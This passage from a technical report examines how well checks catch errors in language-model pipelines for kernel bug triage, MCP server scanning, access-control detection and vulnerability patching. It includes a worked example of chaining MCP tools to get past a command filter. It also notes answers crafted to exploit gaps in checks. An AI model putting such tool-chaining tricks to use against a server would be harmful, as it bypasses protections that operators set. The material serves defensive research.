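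EVIDENT also relies on hand-written substitutes for parts of the kernel. Its substitute memory allocator, for instance, hands out space from a small fixed pool. A mistake in a substitute could hide bugs in every driver that uses it. Li and colleagues therefore claim only that anyone can inspect the harness, checks and substitutes behind a dismissal, not that the system is sound for the original driver.

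### Letting the model decide

The October paper compares EVIDENT with systems in which the model makes the final decision, as it did in LLift. *Towards More Accurate Static Analysis for Taint-Style Bug Detection in Linux Kernel*, by Li, Zhang and colleagues, describes one of these systems, BugLens. BugLens has the model first assume that an attacker fully controls the value and that no guard works. If the value could do no serious harm even then, BugLens drops the warning. For the remaining warnings, the model looks for guards along the path and works out when each applies and how it limits the value. For example, a function might limit a number only when a configuration flag is set. The model can request more source code, and BugLens takes the majority answer from several runs.

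In the original study, BugLens used OpenAI's o3-mini on 251 warnings from SUTURE, an academic tool that tracks untrusted data through the Linux kernel. It kept all 24 real bugs, including four that human reviewers had dismissed, and reduced the false alarms from 227 to 9. On 120 warnings from sound drivers, which included 22 bugs, BugLens missed none with o3-mini, 12 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 13 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

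*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part II* (Li and Pei, 2025), a preprint about the same system, attributes many of the misses to overconfidence. With a simple prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet missed only 1 of the 22 bugs but kept 51 false alarms. When the system also asked it to assess the impact and look for guards, without detailed guidance, it kept only 2 false alarms but missed 17 bugs. Once the model found something that looked like a guard, it tended to treat the code as safe. Detailed instructions reduced this problem for all six models in the study, but only o3-mini missed nothing. Li and Pei suggest adding formal verification, or having the model select the code while a symbolic tool handles the constraints.

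The other comparison system is the coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting. It received each warning and could search the entire kernel source but had no web access.

### Results on 200 warnings

The test set contained 200 warnings from Android kernel drivers. 40 of them were real bugs and 160 were false alarms. SUTURE produced 126 of the warnings, and a detector built on CodeQL produced the other 74. With GPT-5.5, EVIDENT dropped 102 false alarms and no bugs, so it was right about 142 of the 200 warnings, or 71 per cent. In the October comparison, the systems that let GPT-5.5 decide were more accurate overall, at 73 to 76.5 per cent, because they dropped more false alarms, but they also dropped between 11 and 18 of the 40 bugs.

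Accuracy is a poor measure here because it gives a lost bug the same weight as an unnecessary review. A program that dropped all 200 warnings would be 80 per cent accurate, better than any of these systems. In the case least favourable to EVIDENT, a system with 76.5 per cent accuracy would lose only 11 bugs and drop 22 more false alarms than EVIDENT. Even then, EVIDENT is the better choice if losing a bug is at least twice as bad as reviewing a false alarm.

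The June version compares the systems one by one, but only on the SUTURE warnings. All three used GPT-5.5:

| System | False alarms dropped (of 87) | Real bugs dropped (of 39) | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVIDENT | 55 | 0 | 75% |
| BugLens | 58 | 14 | 66% |
| Codex | 55 | 18 | 60% |

EVIDENT had the highest accuracy in that comparison, but the October results, which cover all 200 warnings, reversed the order.

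Many of the lost bugs followed the pattern Li and Pei had described, in which the model accepted a plausible guard that was incomplete or applied only under certain conditions. Sometimes the guard wasn't in the code at all. Linux developers added general input validation to ALSA in 2022, and in some runs the models treated the older Android kernel as if it already had it. In EVIDENT, a model that relies on a remembered guard has to write it into the harness, either as a call to code that doesn't exist in that kernel, which would fail to compile, or as a limit on the input, which the input check would reject. Both BugLens and Codex did find the audio-driver bug with GPT-5.5, so the model could do the individual reasoning step.

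#### Other models and cost

EVIDENT lost no bugs with any of the four models that Li and colleagues tried, and dropped between 78 and 102 of the 160 false alarms. The June version gives separate results for each model on the SUTURE warnings, which contain 87 false alarms and 39 bugs:

| Model | False alarms dropped | Bugs dropped | Bugs kept as "unresolved" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55 | 0 | 0 |
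| GLM-5.1 | 50 | 0 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 40 | 0 | 12 |

The weaker models more often failed to produce an acceptable harness. Some kept looking up definitions until they ran out of attempts, and others invented objects that didn't match the kernel's. These failures left more work for human reviewers but didn't hide any bugs. They also make the weaker models' record of zero wrong dismissals less impressive. With GPT-5.4 mini, 12 of the 39 bugs never reached a verdict, so the system could not have wrongly dismissed them.

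In the June experiments, EVIDENT cost about $0.50 per attempt at a warning with GPT-5.5, compared with $1.20 for Codex. BugLens cost about as much as EVIDENT with the same model. EVIDENT took around ten minutes per warning, most of it in Eva, so 200 warnings would take about 33 hours one after another, but they can run in parallel.

EVIDENT kept many false alarms because Eva lacked facts about the kernel. In June, 28 false alarms remained after a completed analysis with GPT-5.5. Of these, 16 depended on a relation between distant pieces of data, such as a pointer and the field that stores its length. The other 12 involved kernel objects that the harness or the substitutes described too loosely. A stronger language model might reconstruct more of these objects, but some of the missing relations would need a better analyser or more detailed kernel models.

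#### What happens without the safeguards

In June, Li and colleagues also tested EVIDENT without some of its safeguards, on the 126 SUTURE warnings from which the full system had lost no bugs. When the model chose the input ranges itself and no checks followed, Eva's verdicts caused EVIDENT to lose 7 bugs. When the model used `abstract_value` but EVIDENT skipped the checks, EVIDENT still lost 6 because some harnesses never exercised the reported problem. This second configuration was 77 per cent accurate and the full system 75 per cent, so choosing between them by accuracy would have favoured the one that lost bugs.

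The June researchers also tried having code, instead of the model, set the starting point and the connections between objects. This configuration lost no bugs but left 80 of the 126 warnings unresolved, because fixed rules could not rebuild enough of the kernel's state. Letting the model choose and connect objects was therefore useful, even though its choices had to be checked.

### How much the zero proves

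EVIDENT lost none of the 40 bugs, which is compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 7 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. If it lost a proportion p of all such bugs, and the cases were independent, the chance of losing none of 40 would be (1 − p)⁴⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.072. Even a 7 per cent loss rate is far below the 27.5 to 45 per cent of the same bugs that the systems lost when they let GPT-5.5 decide.

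The 40 bugs were probably not independent. SUTURE found 39 of them, all in drivers for sound or for a hardware connection called I2C. If many of them share the same code patterns, they provide less evidence than 40 independent bugs would. If they were equivalent to only 20 independent cases, the upper limit on the loss rate would be about 14 per cent. For the CodeQL detector, the test contained only one bug, which is almost no evidence about the loss rate. Testing four models doesn't solve this problem, since all four were tested on the same bugs.

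All 200 warnings also come from Android kernel drivers, and Li and colleagues note that the results may not carry over to other code. A stronger test would run the checks unchanged on new drivers, preferably with bugs from several detectors, and would include newer models. Stronger models might make fewer mistakes when they decide for themselves, which would reduce EVIDENT's advantage. They might also write harnesses whose faults are harder to detect.

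The labels may also be wrong, because they come from earlier reports and manual review. BugLens found four bugs that SUTURE's reviewers had dismissed, and EVIDENT rediscovered a confirmed vulnerability that both model-based filtering and manual review had missed. If some of the 160 "false alarms" are real bugs, dropping them would count as a success in the test.

The definition of a bug also affects the comparison. The original BugLens study counted only errors with a security impact and found 24 among SUTURE's warnings. The EVIDENT study counted any reachable error, such as an integer overflow that nobody could exploit, and found 39. At least 15 of these would not have counted under the earlier definition. Li and colleagues removed BugLens's impact assessment to make the comparison fairer, but a team that cares only about exploitable bugs might miss fewer of them with BugLens than the table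 suggests.

### Who should make the final decision

*Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) tested several model-based filters on 433 warnings at Tencent. The best approach, which combined a model with static analysis, removed 94 to 98 per cent of the false alarms and kept a high share of the real bugs. Division by zero was the easiest type of bug to handle and null pointers the hardest. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that general coding agents can also filter out most false alarms from security analysers, but may suppress real vulnerabilities too. EVIDENT removes a smaller share of false alarms than the best Tencent approach, though the two studies used different code and kinds of warning.

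EVIDENT's rule has a clear advantage for a team that will review every remaining warning. It leaves 98 of the 200 warnings to review, and these include all 40 bugs. A system that let the model decide would leave 65 warnings, including 29 bugs, if it matched the best October figures for both lost bugs (11) and accuracy (76.5 per cent). With EVIDENT, the team would therefore review 33 more warnings and find 11 more bugs, or one for every three extra warnings.

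The advantage disappears if the team has time for only 65 reviews. If it read EVIDENT's 98 warnings in random order, it would find about 27 bugs on average in the first 65, slightly fewer than the 29 it would find with the other system. The team could combine the two approaches by letting Eva decide which warnings to drop and using a model's opinion only to sort the rest. A wrong opinion would then delay finding a bug, but the warning would still be on the list.

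## Measuring what the checks catch and what they throw away

Li and colleagues could count the bugs that EVIDENT lost because people had already labelled all 200 warnings. A pipeline in daily use has no such labels, and its accepted answers don't show how many right answers the checks rejected. A check's catch rate is the share of wrong answers it rejects, and its wrongful-rejection rate is the share of right answers it rejects. The remaining error is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. To measure any of these, somebody has to decide which answers are right, usually with a slower and stronger check. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026), for example, defines incorrect acceptance against the verdict of a strong verifier.

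### From error rates to wrong results

Let e be the share of the model's answers that are wrong, c the catch rate and r the wrongful-rejection rate. The remaining error is

q = e(1 − c) / (e(1 − c) + (1 − e)(1 − r)).

This is the formula that Zhao and colleagues derived for retries, rewritten with the catch rate. Suppose that 30 per cent of answers are wrong, and that the check catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of the right ones. Out of 1,000 answers:

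| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Wrong | 30 | 270 | 300 |
| Total | 660 | 340 | 1,000 |

The remaining error is 30 out of 660, or about 4.5 per cent, and about a fifth of the rejected answers were right. The remaining error depends on the model as much as on the check. The same check would leave an error of 1.2 per cent if the model were wrong 10 per cent of the time, and 14 per cent if it were wrong 60 per cent of the time. A team can therefore infer little about hard code from a low remaining error on easy code, even if the check works equally well on both.

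If a pipeline has ten such steps in a row and their errors are independent, the probability that all ten accepted answers are right is 0.955¹⁰, or about 63 per cent. To raise that to 95 per cent without improving the model, the checks would have to catch about 99 per cent of wrong answers.

Wei (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs*, states a general bound of this kind. If every step has passed its check and the checks err independently, the probability that all the outputs are right is at least p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ, where each p is the reliability of one check. The bound holds if p is the share of accepted answers that are right, which is 1 − q. But Wei calls 1 − p the probability of a false positive, which a reader could take to mean the share of wrong answers that pass, and under that reading the bound can fail. If a model were wrong 90 per cent of the time, the check in the example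 would catch 90 per cent of errors but still accept 90 right and 90 wrong answers out of 1,000, so only half the accepted answers would be right. Wei's paper is a design proposal without experiments, so a team has to measure p for its own model and checks.

Errors are often not independent. If a model misreads a macro, it may misread it in every function that uses it. Errors are then concentrated in fewer runs, and the estimate of 63 per cent is too pessimistic. With a 4.5 per cent error rate at each step, and without assuming independence, the probability that all ten answers are right can be anywhere from 55 to 95 per cent. It is lowest when no run contains more than one error, and highest when every run that contains an error has all ten answers wrong.

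Shared mistakes do more harm when several checks examine the same answer. Suppose the check is a second model whose verdict varies between runs, and the pipeline takes the majority of three verdicts. If the verdicts were independent, majority voting would accept only 2.8 per cent of wrong answers, and the remaining error would fall from 4.5 to 1.2 per cent. But suppose one wrong answer in eight is so misleading that the model accepts it 80 per cent of the time, and the model always rejects the others. A single run still accepts 10 per cent of wrong answers on average, but majority voting now accepts 11.2 per cent, and the remaining error rises to 4.7 per cent. In general, voting does harm when it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones (*Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, 2026).

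Different models share mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of models often give the same wrong answer, especially when both are accurate overall. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84 per cent, below the best single model's 91 per cent. The rate of shared mistakes may differ for questions about code.

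### SCAN-MCP and its filters

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way for AI applications to use outside tools. Developers publish servers that offer tools, such as one that reads files or opens web pages. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes SCAN-MCP, a pipeline that looks for security flaws in these servers, including flaws that appear only when an attacker combines tools. For example, a server's `execute_command` tool may refuse any command that contains `rm`, which deletes files, while its `write_file` tool saves any text. An attacker can save a script that contains `rm` and run it, because `execute_command` doesn't look inside the script.

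SCAN-MCP works in three stages:

1. Code searches the server for places where it registers tools, and a model proposes which function carries out each tool. The pipeline accepts a proposal only if the function is in the server's own reachable code, the surrounding code connects it to the tool, and the reported location checks out in the source. A parser then extracts the function and the local functions it calls, which together form a slice.
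2. The model labels the sources and sinks in each slice and proposes flows between them. For every ordered pair of tools, it also answers two yes-or-no questions: could one tool supply data to the other, and could it create a condition that the other needs? Code uses the answers to build a graph of tools and search it for chains.
3. For each surviving candidate, the model writes a sketch of an attack, with the tool calls, the inputs and an effect that somebody could observe, such as a new file. The candidate then counts as a report. Analysts try out selected reports by hand in an isolated virtual machine.

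Six deterministic gates control the search for chains. A pair of tools enters the graph only if the model answered yes to at least one question. A chain must start at a tool with an untrusted source, end at a tool with a dangerous sink, follow connections in the graph without repeating a tool, include at least one transfer of data, and contain no more than four tools. The gates act on labels and answers that the model wrote, so, as in IRIS, one missing label can hide every flaw that depends on it.

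SCAN-MCP produced 27,123 reports on 10,121 servers. Zha and colleagues tested the reports from 100 of these servers, sampled in proportion to marketplace and programming language. They reproduced the predicted effect for 124 of 150 reports (83 per cent). The effect appeared for 105 of the 130 reports about single tools and 19 of the 20 about chains. They also tried the last tool in each of those 19 chains by itself, and the effect never appeared. Some of the 26 unconfirmed reports may describe real flaws, because the analysts sometimes lacked a login or a storage service that the attack needed.

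The 83 per cent figure may not hold for all 27,123 reports. Zha and colleagues give a 95 per cent confidence interval of 77 to 89 per cent, but they calculated it as if the reports were independent. The 19 confirmed chains came from nine servers, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The sample also included no chain reports from servers with at least 50 tools, which supplied 31 per cent of the chain reports in the full collection.

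#### What the filters removed

Zha and colleagues also ran the system on the same 100 servers with parts removed:

| Version | Reports | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 150 | 124 | 83% |
| Without slicing | 215 | 46 | 21% |
| Without filters | 519 | 168 | 32% |
| Without the search for chains | 130 | 105 | 81% |
| Model alone, given the whole repository | 126 | 64 | 51% |

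The filters look for evidence in the source code, such as known file or network operations, and discard proposals that lack it. Without them, the system found all 124 confirmed flaws that the full system found, plus 44 more, but its unconfirmed reports rose from 26 to 351. If every unconfirmed report counts as wrong, the filters removed 93 per cent of the wrong reports (325 of 351) and 26 per cent of the real flaws (44 of 168), and 17 per cent of the reports they kept were wrong (26 of 150).

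A team that saw only the 83 per cent would not know that the filters had thrown away a quarter of the flaws in their input. The filters may still be worth keeping, because without them analysts would have to test 369 more reports, or more than eight for each additional flaw found, and each test can require setting up a server by hand.

The 26 per cent also leaves out flaws that never reached the filters. The model alone found 44 single-tool flaws that the full system missed. These are a different set from the 44 that the filters removed, which included 8 chains. AI-Infra-Guard, a model-based analyser from Tencent, found 43 that SCAN-MCP missed. The total number of missed flaws is unknown because nobody knows how many the 100 servers contain.

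Removing the slices hurt the results more than removing the filters. The share of confirmed reports fell to 21 per cent and the system found no chains, because the filters that were still running could not make up for worse input. SCAN-MCP also drops any tool whose function it can't identify, which happened to 9,654 of the 90,200 tools in the full collection. Those tools have no reports because the system did not check them.

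#### Rejections that were not catches

Zha and colleagues also list the share of proposals that the system rejected at each step. The highest is 79 per cent (7,785 of 9,871), for connections between tools. Most of these rejections are the model's own "no" answers, not errors that a check caught. The pipeline asks the model about every ordered pair, counts each recorded decision as a proposal, and rejects a pair if the model answers no to both questions. The researchers reviewed the surviving connections by hand and found about 98 per cent of them correct, but they report no such review of the rejected pairs.

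A low rejection rate is just as hard to interpret. When the model matched tools to functions, the source checks rejected about 0.4 per cent of 668 proposals. Nearly all the proposals were right, so the checks had few errors to catch. The figure doesn't show how many errors they would have caught from a worse model.

The model also had to cite code for every source and sink, but the pipeline enforced this mainly through the prompt. The automatic tests searched for keywords and patterns and did not compare whole citations with the source code. Zha and colleagues later made that comparison for 2,792 labels. The cited text matched the code exactly in 2,418 cases and after normalisation in another 200. The remaining 174, or 6 per cent, did not match. The researchers also examined 38 citations that were not literal copies and found that 35 referred to the right code, while three pointed to unrelated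 functions in slices that were too large.

The pipeline could make the same comparison during the analysis at almost no cost, which would catch invented quotations but not irrelevant ones.

### A gain that a human reviewer could not confirm

*ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) looks for broken access control, as when a web application lets any logged-in user read another customer's invoice. The system first lists the application's routes (the addresses and methods through which it accepts requests), then has a model examine them one at a time. In a step called invariant falsification, the model states what the route should guarantee, looks for the code that enforces the guarantee, and describes a request that would break it. It reports a flaw only if the enforcement is missing or inadequate.

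A test of the falsification step on 30 disclosed flaws in 25 open-source projects compared the system with a version that asked only for a type of flaw and a reason. With falsification, the average number of reports per test case fell from 119 to 77, while the number of known flaws found rose from 18 to 19. Claude Opus 4.8 judged a sample of the reports against the code and confirmed 51 per cent of those made with falsification and 41 per cent of those made without it.

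A security researcher then judged 100 of the same reports without seeing the model's verdicts. Among the 73 that the researcher and the model both read as claims about access control, the researcher confirmed 42 per cent with falsification and 43 per cent without it, while the model had confirmed 50 and 43 per cent. The researcher's review could not confirm the gain in precision at this sample size, so Duarte and colleagues present it as the model's measurement.

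The reviewer's result doesn't disprove the gain either. With 73 reports split between two versions, the difference has a margin of error of about 23 percentage points. The reviewer would have needed roughly 400 reports from each version to detect a ten-point gain reliably.

Falsification may also have removed real flaws. Multiplying the average number of reports by the model's confirmation rates gives about 48 sound reports per test case without falsification and 39 with it. The human reviewer's rates give 51 and 32. These estimates are rough, and several reports may describe the same flaw. Still, a steady result on 30 known flaws does not rule out losses among the unknown ones.

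Each test case includes the developers' fixed version of the code, so researchers can also search directly for errors that the checks accepted. A correct report about the old version should disappear when the system analyses the fixed one. Two of the 19 detections remained, so Duarte and colleagues counted only 17 as fully correct. On a separate set of small Python programs with labelled safe cases, the system found 85 per cent of the injection flaws but also flagged 42 per cent of the safe cases. With Claude Sonnet 5 instead of the cheaper MiniMax-2.5, it found 95 per cent of the flaws and flagged 14 per cent of the safe cases.

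### Separating a check from its feedback

A check can improve results by removing wrong answers or by helping the model correct them. *Bulkhead* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the second effect in a system that finds and repairs flaws in container software. A container is an isolated environment for running programs, and these flaws let a program inside it reach files on the host machine.

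In Bulkhead, a language model writes a patch and then describes the patch's behaviour for Spin, a tool that explores every state of a small abstract system. The researchers fixed the attacker's possible actions and the safety properties in advance, so the language model can't weaken the goal. If Spin finds a violation, it returns the steps that led there, and the language model gets at most two attempts to repair the patch.

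On 25 known vulnerabilities, Bulkhead produced 24 patches that passed every test. When Fan and colleagues withheld Spin's counterexamples from the model, 24 patches still compiled but only 17 passed. Spin stayed in the final evaluation of both versions, so the seven extra successes measure the value of its feedback. They don't measure how many bad patches would get through without Spin. To measure that, the researchers would have to count the patches that Spin accepts but that fail when tested with the original attack or ordinary commands.

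Their tests of the detection stage again show how much the input matters. On the same 25 vulnerabilities, the full system found 23 and raised 5 false alarms. Without the code path from the untrusted input to the dangerous operation, it found 13 and raised 12 false alarms. Without descriptions of how earlier flaws worked, it found 8 and raised 11. Each kind of information reduced both missed vulnerabilities and false alarms, whereas a filter usually reduces false alarms at the risk of missing more bugs.

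In 82 current projects, Bulkhead examined 271 functions that handle interactions between containers and the host. It flagged 35 as possible flaws, and Fan and colleagues confirmed 20 of them by running attacks. They attempted attacks only on the flagged functions, so nobody knows how many flaws remain among the other 236.

### How to test a check

A check can have a high catch rate because it rejects almost everything. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 19 models write checks for 222 tasks and ran the checks on 4,993 answers already known to be right or wrong. Depending on the model, the checks rejected 79 to 96 per cent of wrong answers but accepted only 21 to 70 per cent of right ones. In the records analysed in detail, at least 88 per cent of the wrongful rejections came from checks that rejected every answer to their task. In a banking task, GPT-6 Astra left a harmless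 query out of its list of permitted tools, and its check rejected all nine right answers. The model had tested the check, but its test answers didn't include that query either.

The following procedure exposes both kinds of error:

1. Collect right answers in several forms. For the earlier loop, "y = 2x and x ≤ 10" and "x < 11 and y = x + x" are equally good invariants for whole numbers, but a check that compares text would reject one of them.
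2. Plant known errors by changing one detail of a right answer, such as moving a bound by one, dropping a condition or citing the wrong line. Include answers that try to exploit gaps in the check. Add mistakes that the model has really made and report them separately, because planted errors may be easier to catch.
3. Test the test set. Replace the check with one that accepts everything, one that rejects everything and one that accepts only a single reference answer. The set should expose all three. Then disable one condition of the real check at a time. If no result changes, the set doesn't test that condition. Yin and colleagues used tests like these on existing benchmarks and dropped 45 of 267 tasks, 35 of them because the grading program counted skipped tests as passes.
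4. Draw random samples of accepted and rejected answers from real use. Have someone label them with a stronger method, such as a proof, a test run or a careful manual review, without seeing the check's verdict. Keep a separate category for cases that nobody can settle.
5. Run the pipeline with and without the check and count the real findings in each version. In the October test of EVIDENT, for example, the version without harness validation lost 1 of 40 real bugs and the full version lost none.
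6. If a model is part of the check, repeat the measurement. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) reports that three runs of the same model-based filter kept 68, 64 and 60 of 68 real findings.

The samples in step 4 need weighting, because a pipeline rarely accepts and rejects equal numbers of answers. Suppose it has accepted 660 answers and rejected 340, and a reviewer labels 100 of each. The reviewer finds 5 wrong answers among the accepted ones and 21 right answers among the rejected ones. Scaled to all 1,000 answers, that gives about 33 accepted errors and 71 wrongful rejections. By this estimate, the checks caught 269 of 302 wrong answers, a catch rate of 89 per cent, and rejected 71 of 698 right answers, a wrongful-rejection rate of 10 per cent. Labelling only the accepted answers would have given the remaining error but neither of these rates.

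A report on a check should include both rates and the number of labelled answers used to estimate them. With 5 errors in a sample of 100 accepted answers, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the remaining error rate is about 2 to 11 per cent. That uncertainty alone means the catch rate could be between 78 and 96 per cent. Even if the reviewer had found no errors in the sample, the remaining error rate could still be about 3 per cent, which would spoil roughly a quarter of ten-step runs if errors were independent.

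## Why patches and fuzzing harnesses can pass every test and still be wrong

A pipeline that uses a model to write a patch usually checks it by building the patched program, replaying the input that caused the crash and running the project's existing tests. These checks only sample the program's behaviour, so a patch can pass all of them while the defect stays reachable along another path, as *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) points out.

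*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) gives an example from PHP, whose `range` function builds a list between two endpoints. The old code added up the endpoints' internal type codes to decide whether both were text. For `range(9.9, [])`, it wrongly decided that they were, tried to read a value as text and crashed. PHP's developers replaced the faulty condition. Another possible patch keeps the condition but raises an error just before the unsafe read if either endpoint is not text. Both patches compile, stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests. But the second patch rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, which PHP is meant to accept by converting `'0'` to a number.

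| Check | What passing shows |
|---|---|
| Build | The compiler accepts the patched program |
| Crash replay | The known input no longer crashes it |
| Existing tests | Behaviour that somebody had already tested still works |
| The developers' new test | The program gives the intended results on a few inputs close to the bug |

Only the last check separates the two PHP patches. A pipeline repairing a new bug can't run that check, because developers write the test together with their own fix. The pipeline can establish only that a patch compiles, passes the existing tests and stops the crash. Team Atlanta's *Ensembles of Agents for Robust and Effective Automated Patching* calls this plausibility.

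Replaying a crashing input only once can miss a bug that the patch didn't fix. In one competition task, a bug in the Linux system manager systemd caused a crash only on the second run of the same input. A pipeline that replayed the input once would have accepted any patch that compiled, including one that changed nothing. Le and colleagues replay each input ten times.

### What experts found in patches that had passed

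The best evidence on how often plausible patches are wrong comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Teams built systems to find and patch security flaws without human help. In the 2025 final, seven systems worked for about 143 hours on versions of real C and Java projects. The organisers had planted 63 vulnerabilities, most of them written for the competition so that models could not have seen the fixes. A patch earned up to six points, and an input that triggered a flaw earned up to two. According to the winning team's report, *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), the organisers also assessed the patches by hand after the competition.

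In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) later ran two general patching agents on the same 63 vulnerabilities: Claude Code and a minimal agent that only searches the code and writes patches. Both received the crash input and the crash report. Two experts reviewed the patches that compiled, stopped the crash and passed the project's tests. They judged 20 of 53 from Claude Code (37.7 per cent) and 26 of 57 from the minimal agent (45.6 per cent) to be wrong.

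These figures seem to count vulnerabilities, not single patches, because the 33 and 31 successes match the number of vulnerabilities each agent fixed in at least one of three runs. If so, a team that takes the first plausible patch would probably get a wrong one more often than these rates suggest.

Two of the more accurate competition systems did better than the two agents. The organisers rejected 6 of 37 patches (16 per cent) from Team Atlanta, the winner, and 5 of 24 (21 per cent) from Trail of Bits. The comparison is loose because the competing systems could choose which patches to submit, and some rejected patches may have failed on crash inputs that other teams had found.

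### Newer models and stronger tests

Both agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) repeats the test with ten combinations of agents and models from February 2026, and its reviewers read all 630 patches. The best combination fixed about 45 of the 63 vulnerabilities, up from 33 for Claude Code in 2025. About 20 per cent of its plausible patches were wrong, compared with about 40 per cent for the weakest combination. Each combination ran only once, so small differences between them mean little.

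Le and colleagues judged patches for 112 past bugs in C, C++, Go and Rust projects using the developers' own tests instead of expert review. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped the crash in 90 per cent of cases, but about a third of those patches (33 of 101) failed the developers' test for the bug. The projects' existing tests caught very little, since 95 per cent of all patches passed them. Some of the 33 patches may have been acceptable, because a developer's test can require one design where another would work.

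Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, measured how much stronger automatic checks add. They chose 213 C and C++ bugs whose cause lies outside the functions listed in the crash report. To stop models from recalling the published fix, they moved each bug into a newer version of its project and rewrote the code around it. They then used fuzzing, which runs a program on large numbers of generated inputs, to collect two sets of inputs for each bug. One set crashes the flawed program but not a correctly fixed one, and the other is harmless to both. An accepted patch had to stop every crash in the first set, produce the same output as the correct fix on the second, and pass the project's tests. The results for the strongest agent, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, were:

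| Requirement | Share of the 213 tasks |
|---|---|
| The original crash stops | 97.2% |
| All related crashes stop | 81.7% |
| All related crashes stop, and the program otherwise behaves like the correct fix | 59.2% |

Manual review showed that about 7 per cent of the accepted Codex patches fixed the cause only partly, which lowers the share of full fixes to about 55 per cent. So about 43 per cent of the patches that stopped the original crash were wrong or incomplete. This failure rate would probably be lower on ordinary bugs, because the researchers chose cases where the crash report points to the wrong place.

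Without the comparison of outputs, the share of tasks counted as solved would have been 8 percentage points higher on average across eleven agents. Shen and colleagues inspected all 18 Codex patches that had failed only this comparison and found that all of them were wrong. A pipeline in real use has no correct fix to compare with. It can compare the patched program with the original on harmless inputs, but it will also flag patches that rightly change the program's behaviour.

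### Five kinds of wrong patch

A patch can stop a reported crash without fixing its cause. The Ruby interpreter mruby compiles a program and then runs the compiled code. The compiler must pack the arguments of a call into an array if there are 15 or more. In one case it used the wrong limit and left 15 arguments unpacked, so the running code treated an ordinary value as an array and read invalid memory. The developers corrected the limit. An agent that Shen and colleagues tested instead added a check at the point of the crash to confirm that the value is an array. This stops the reported crash, which occurs in an assignment to part of a string, but a similar assignment to part of an array still crashes. If the first argument happens to be an array, the check passes and the program silently uses that array's contents as the full argument list. A second crash input, with an array in place of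 the string, would have exposed the remaining crash. To catch the silent error, the pipeline would have had to compare outputs.

A patch can pass its test while fixing only part of the flaw. XML inside a PDF file can make the parser load other files from the computer. In the competition's version of PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, agents tightened the parser's settings but omitted a critical one. Replaying the one attack included with the report did not reveal the gap. Replaying a collection of known attacks of this type might have revealed it, as might a static rule that requires the complete list of settings.

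**Changing what the program does.** Commons Compress, another Java library, unpacks archives, and an archive can contain a link that points outside the destination folder. A patch for this should only check where each link leads, but one patch also rewrote relative links as absolute paths, so the links would break if somebody later moved the folder. The project's tests didn't cover this. A pipeline could have unpacked harmless archives with the old and new versions and compared the results.

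A patch can fix one bug and introduce another. In systemd, a patch fixed a pointer to freed memory by removing the call that freed it. The pointer stays valid, but the program never releases the memory. A leak detector running on ordinary inputs would have reported this. Such errors seem to be less common than changed behaviour. In PatchBench, 96 per cent of patches on average caused no new memory errors on harmless inputs, while only about 76 per cent passed the comparison of outputs.

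**Missing domain knowledge.** The network analyser Wireshark has a function called `tvb_reported_length` that returns a packet's declared length, which an attacker can set to any number. Many of the agents in Team Atlanta's 2026 test kept using this value to size a memory operation, as if Wireshark had verified it. A taint rule that marks the result as untrusted would flag every such use, and a test packet with a false length might trigger the error. But whoever writes either check must first know that the function returns an unverified length.

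Team Atlanta sorted the 145 wrong patches from that test by kind, into overlapping groups. The largest groups were patches that changed or broke behaviour (55), treated the symptom (38) or had a guard that was too weak (28). The order may be different for errors that tests catch. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) covers both repair errors that tests catch and those they miss. The most common mistake there was misidentifying the cause, and only 16 per cent of the errors passed all the developers' tests.

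Checks that run code can also reject good patches. In one of Le and colleagues' cases, an agent correctly fixed a flaw in the web framework Fiber and, as instructed, extended an existing test. Fiber's developers had also edited that test file, so the evaluation program could not insert the developers' version and recorded a failure. Conflicts like this affected up to about 32 per cent of cases in a full run. The researchers solved this by restoring the original test files before adding the developers' test.

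### What the more accurate systems had in common

Zhang and colleagues note that the more accurate competition systems tested each patch on several crash inputs, fuzzed the patched program or had a model reflect on its own attempts. Shellphish, whose 11 counted patches were all correct, used up to 20 crash inputs per vulnerability and fuzzed for five minutes after each patch.

Less accurate systems used some of the same checks. Theori's system tested patches on every crash input it had and used reflection, but only 32 per cent of its 63 patches were correct. Fuzzing Brain's system tried up to five crash inputs before submitting a patch, and 23 per cent of its 60 patches were correct. Most of the two systems' wrong patches came in bursts on one or two tasks. Zhang and colleagues think this may reflect submission strategy, such as generating patches in parallel without removing duplicates properly.

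The competition therefore shows at most a correlation. The systems patched different bugs and differed in many other ways, and nobody has yet rerun them with one check removed at a time. With only 11 patches, Shellphish's perfect record is also compatible with a true error rate of up to about 24 per cent.

PatchBench gives better evidence for using several crash inputs, because the same patches went through each check. Of the 207 Codex patches that stopped the original crash, 33 failed on related crash inputs. Most of these inputs came from a fuzzer that starts from the known crash and explores nearby paths. It found a median of 33 new crash inputs per bug, compared with 4 from ordinary fuzzing. Each method ran for ten minutes, so a pipeline could run this check on most patches.

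### Harnesses that fuzz the wrong thing

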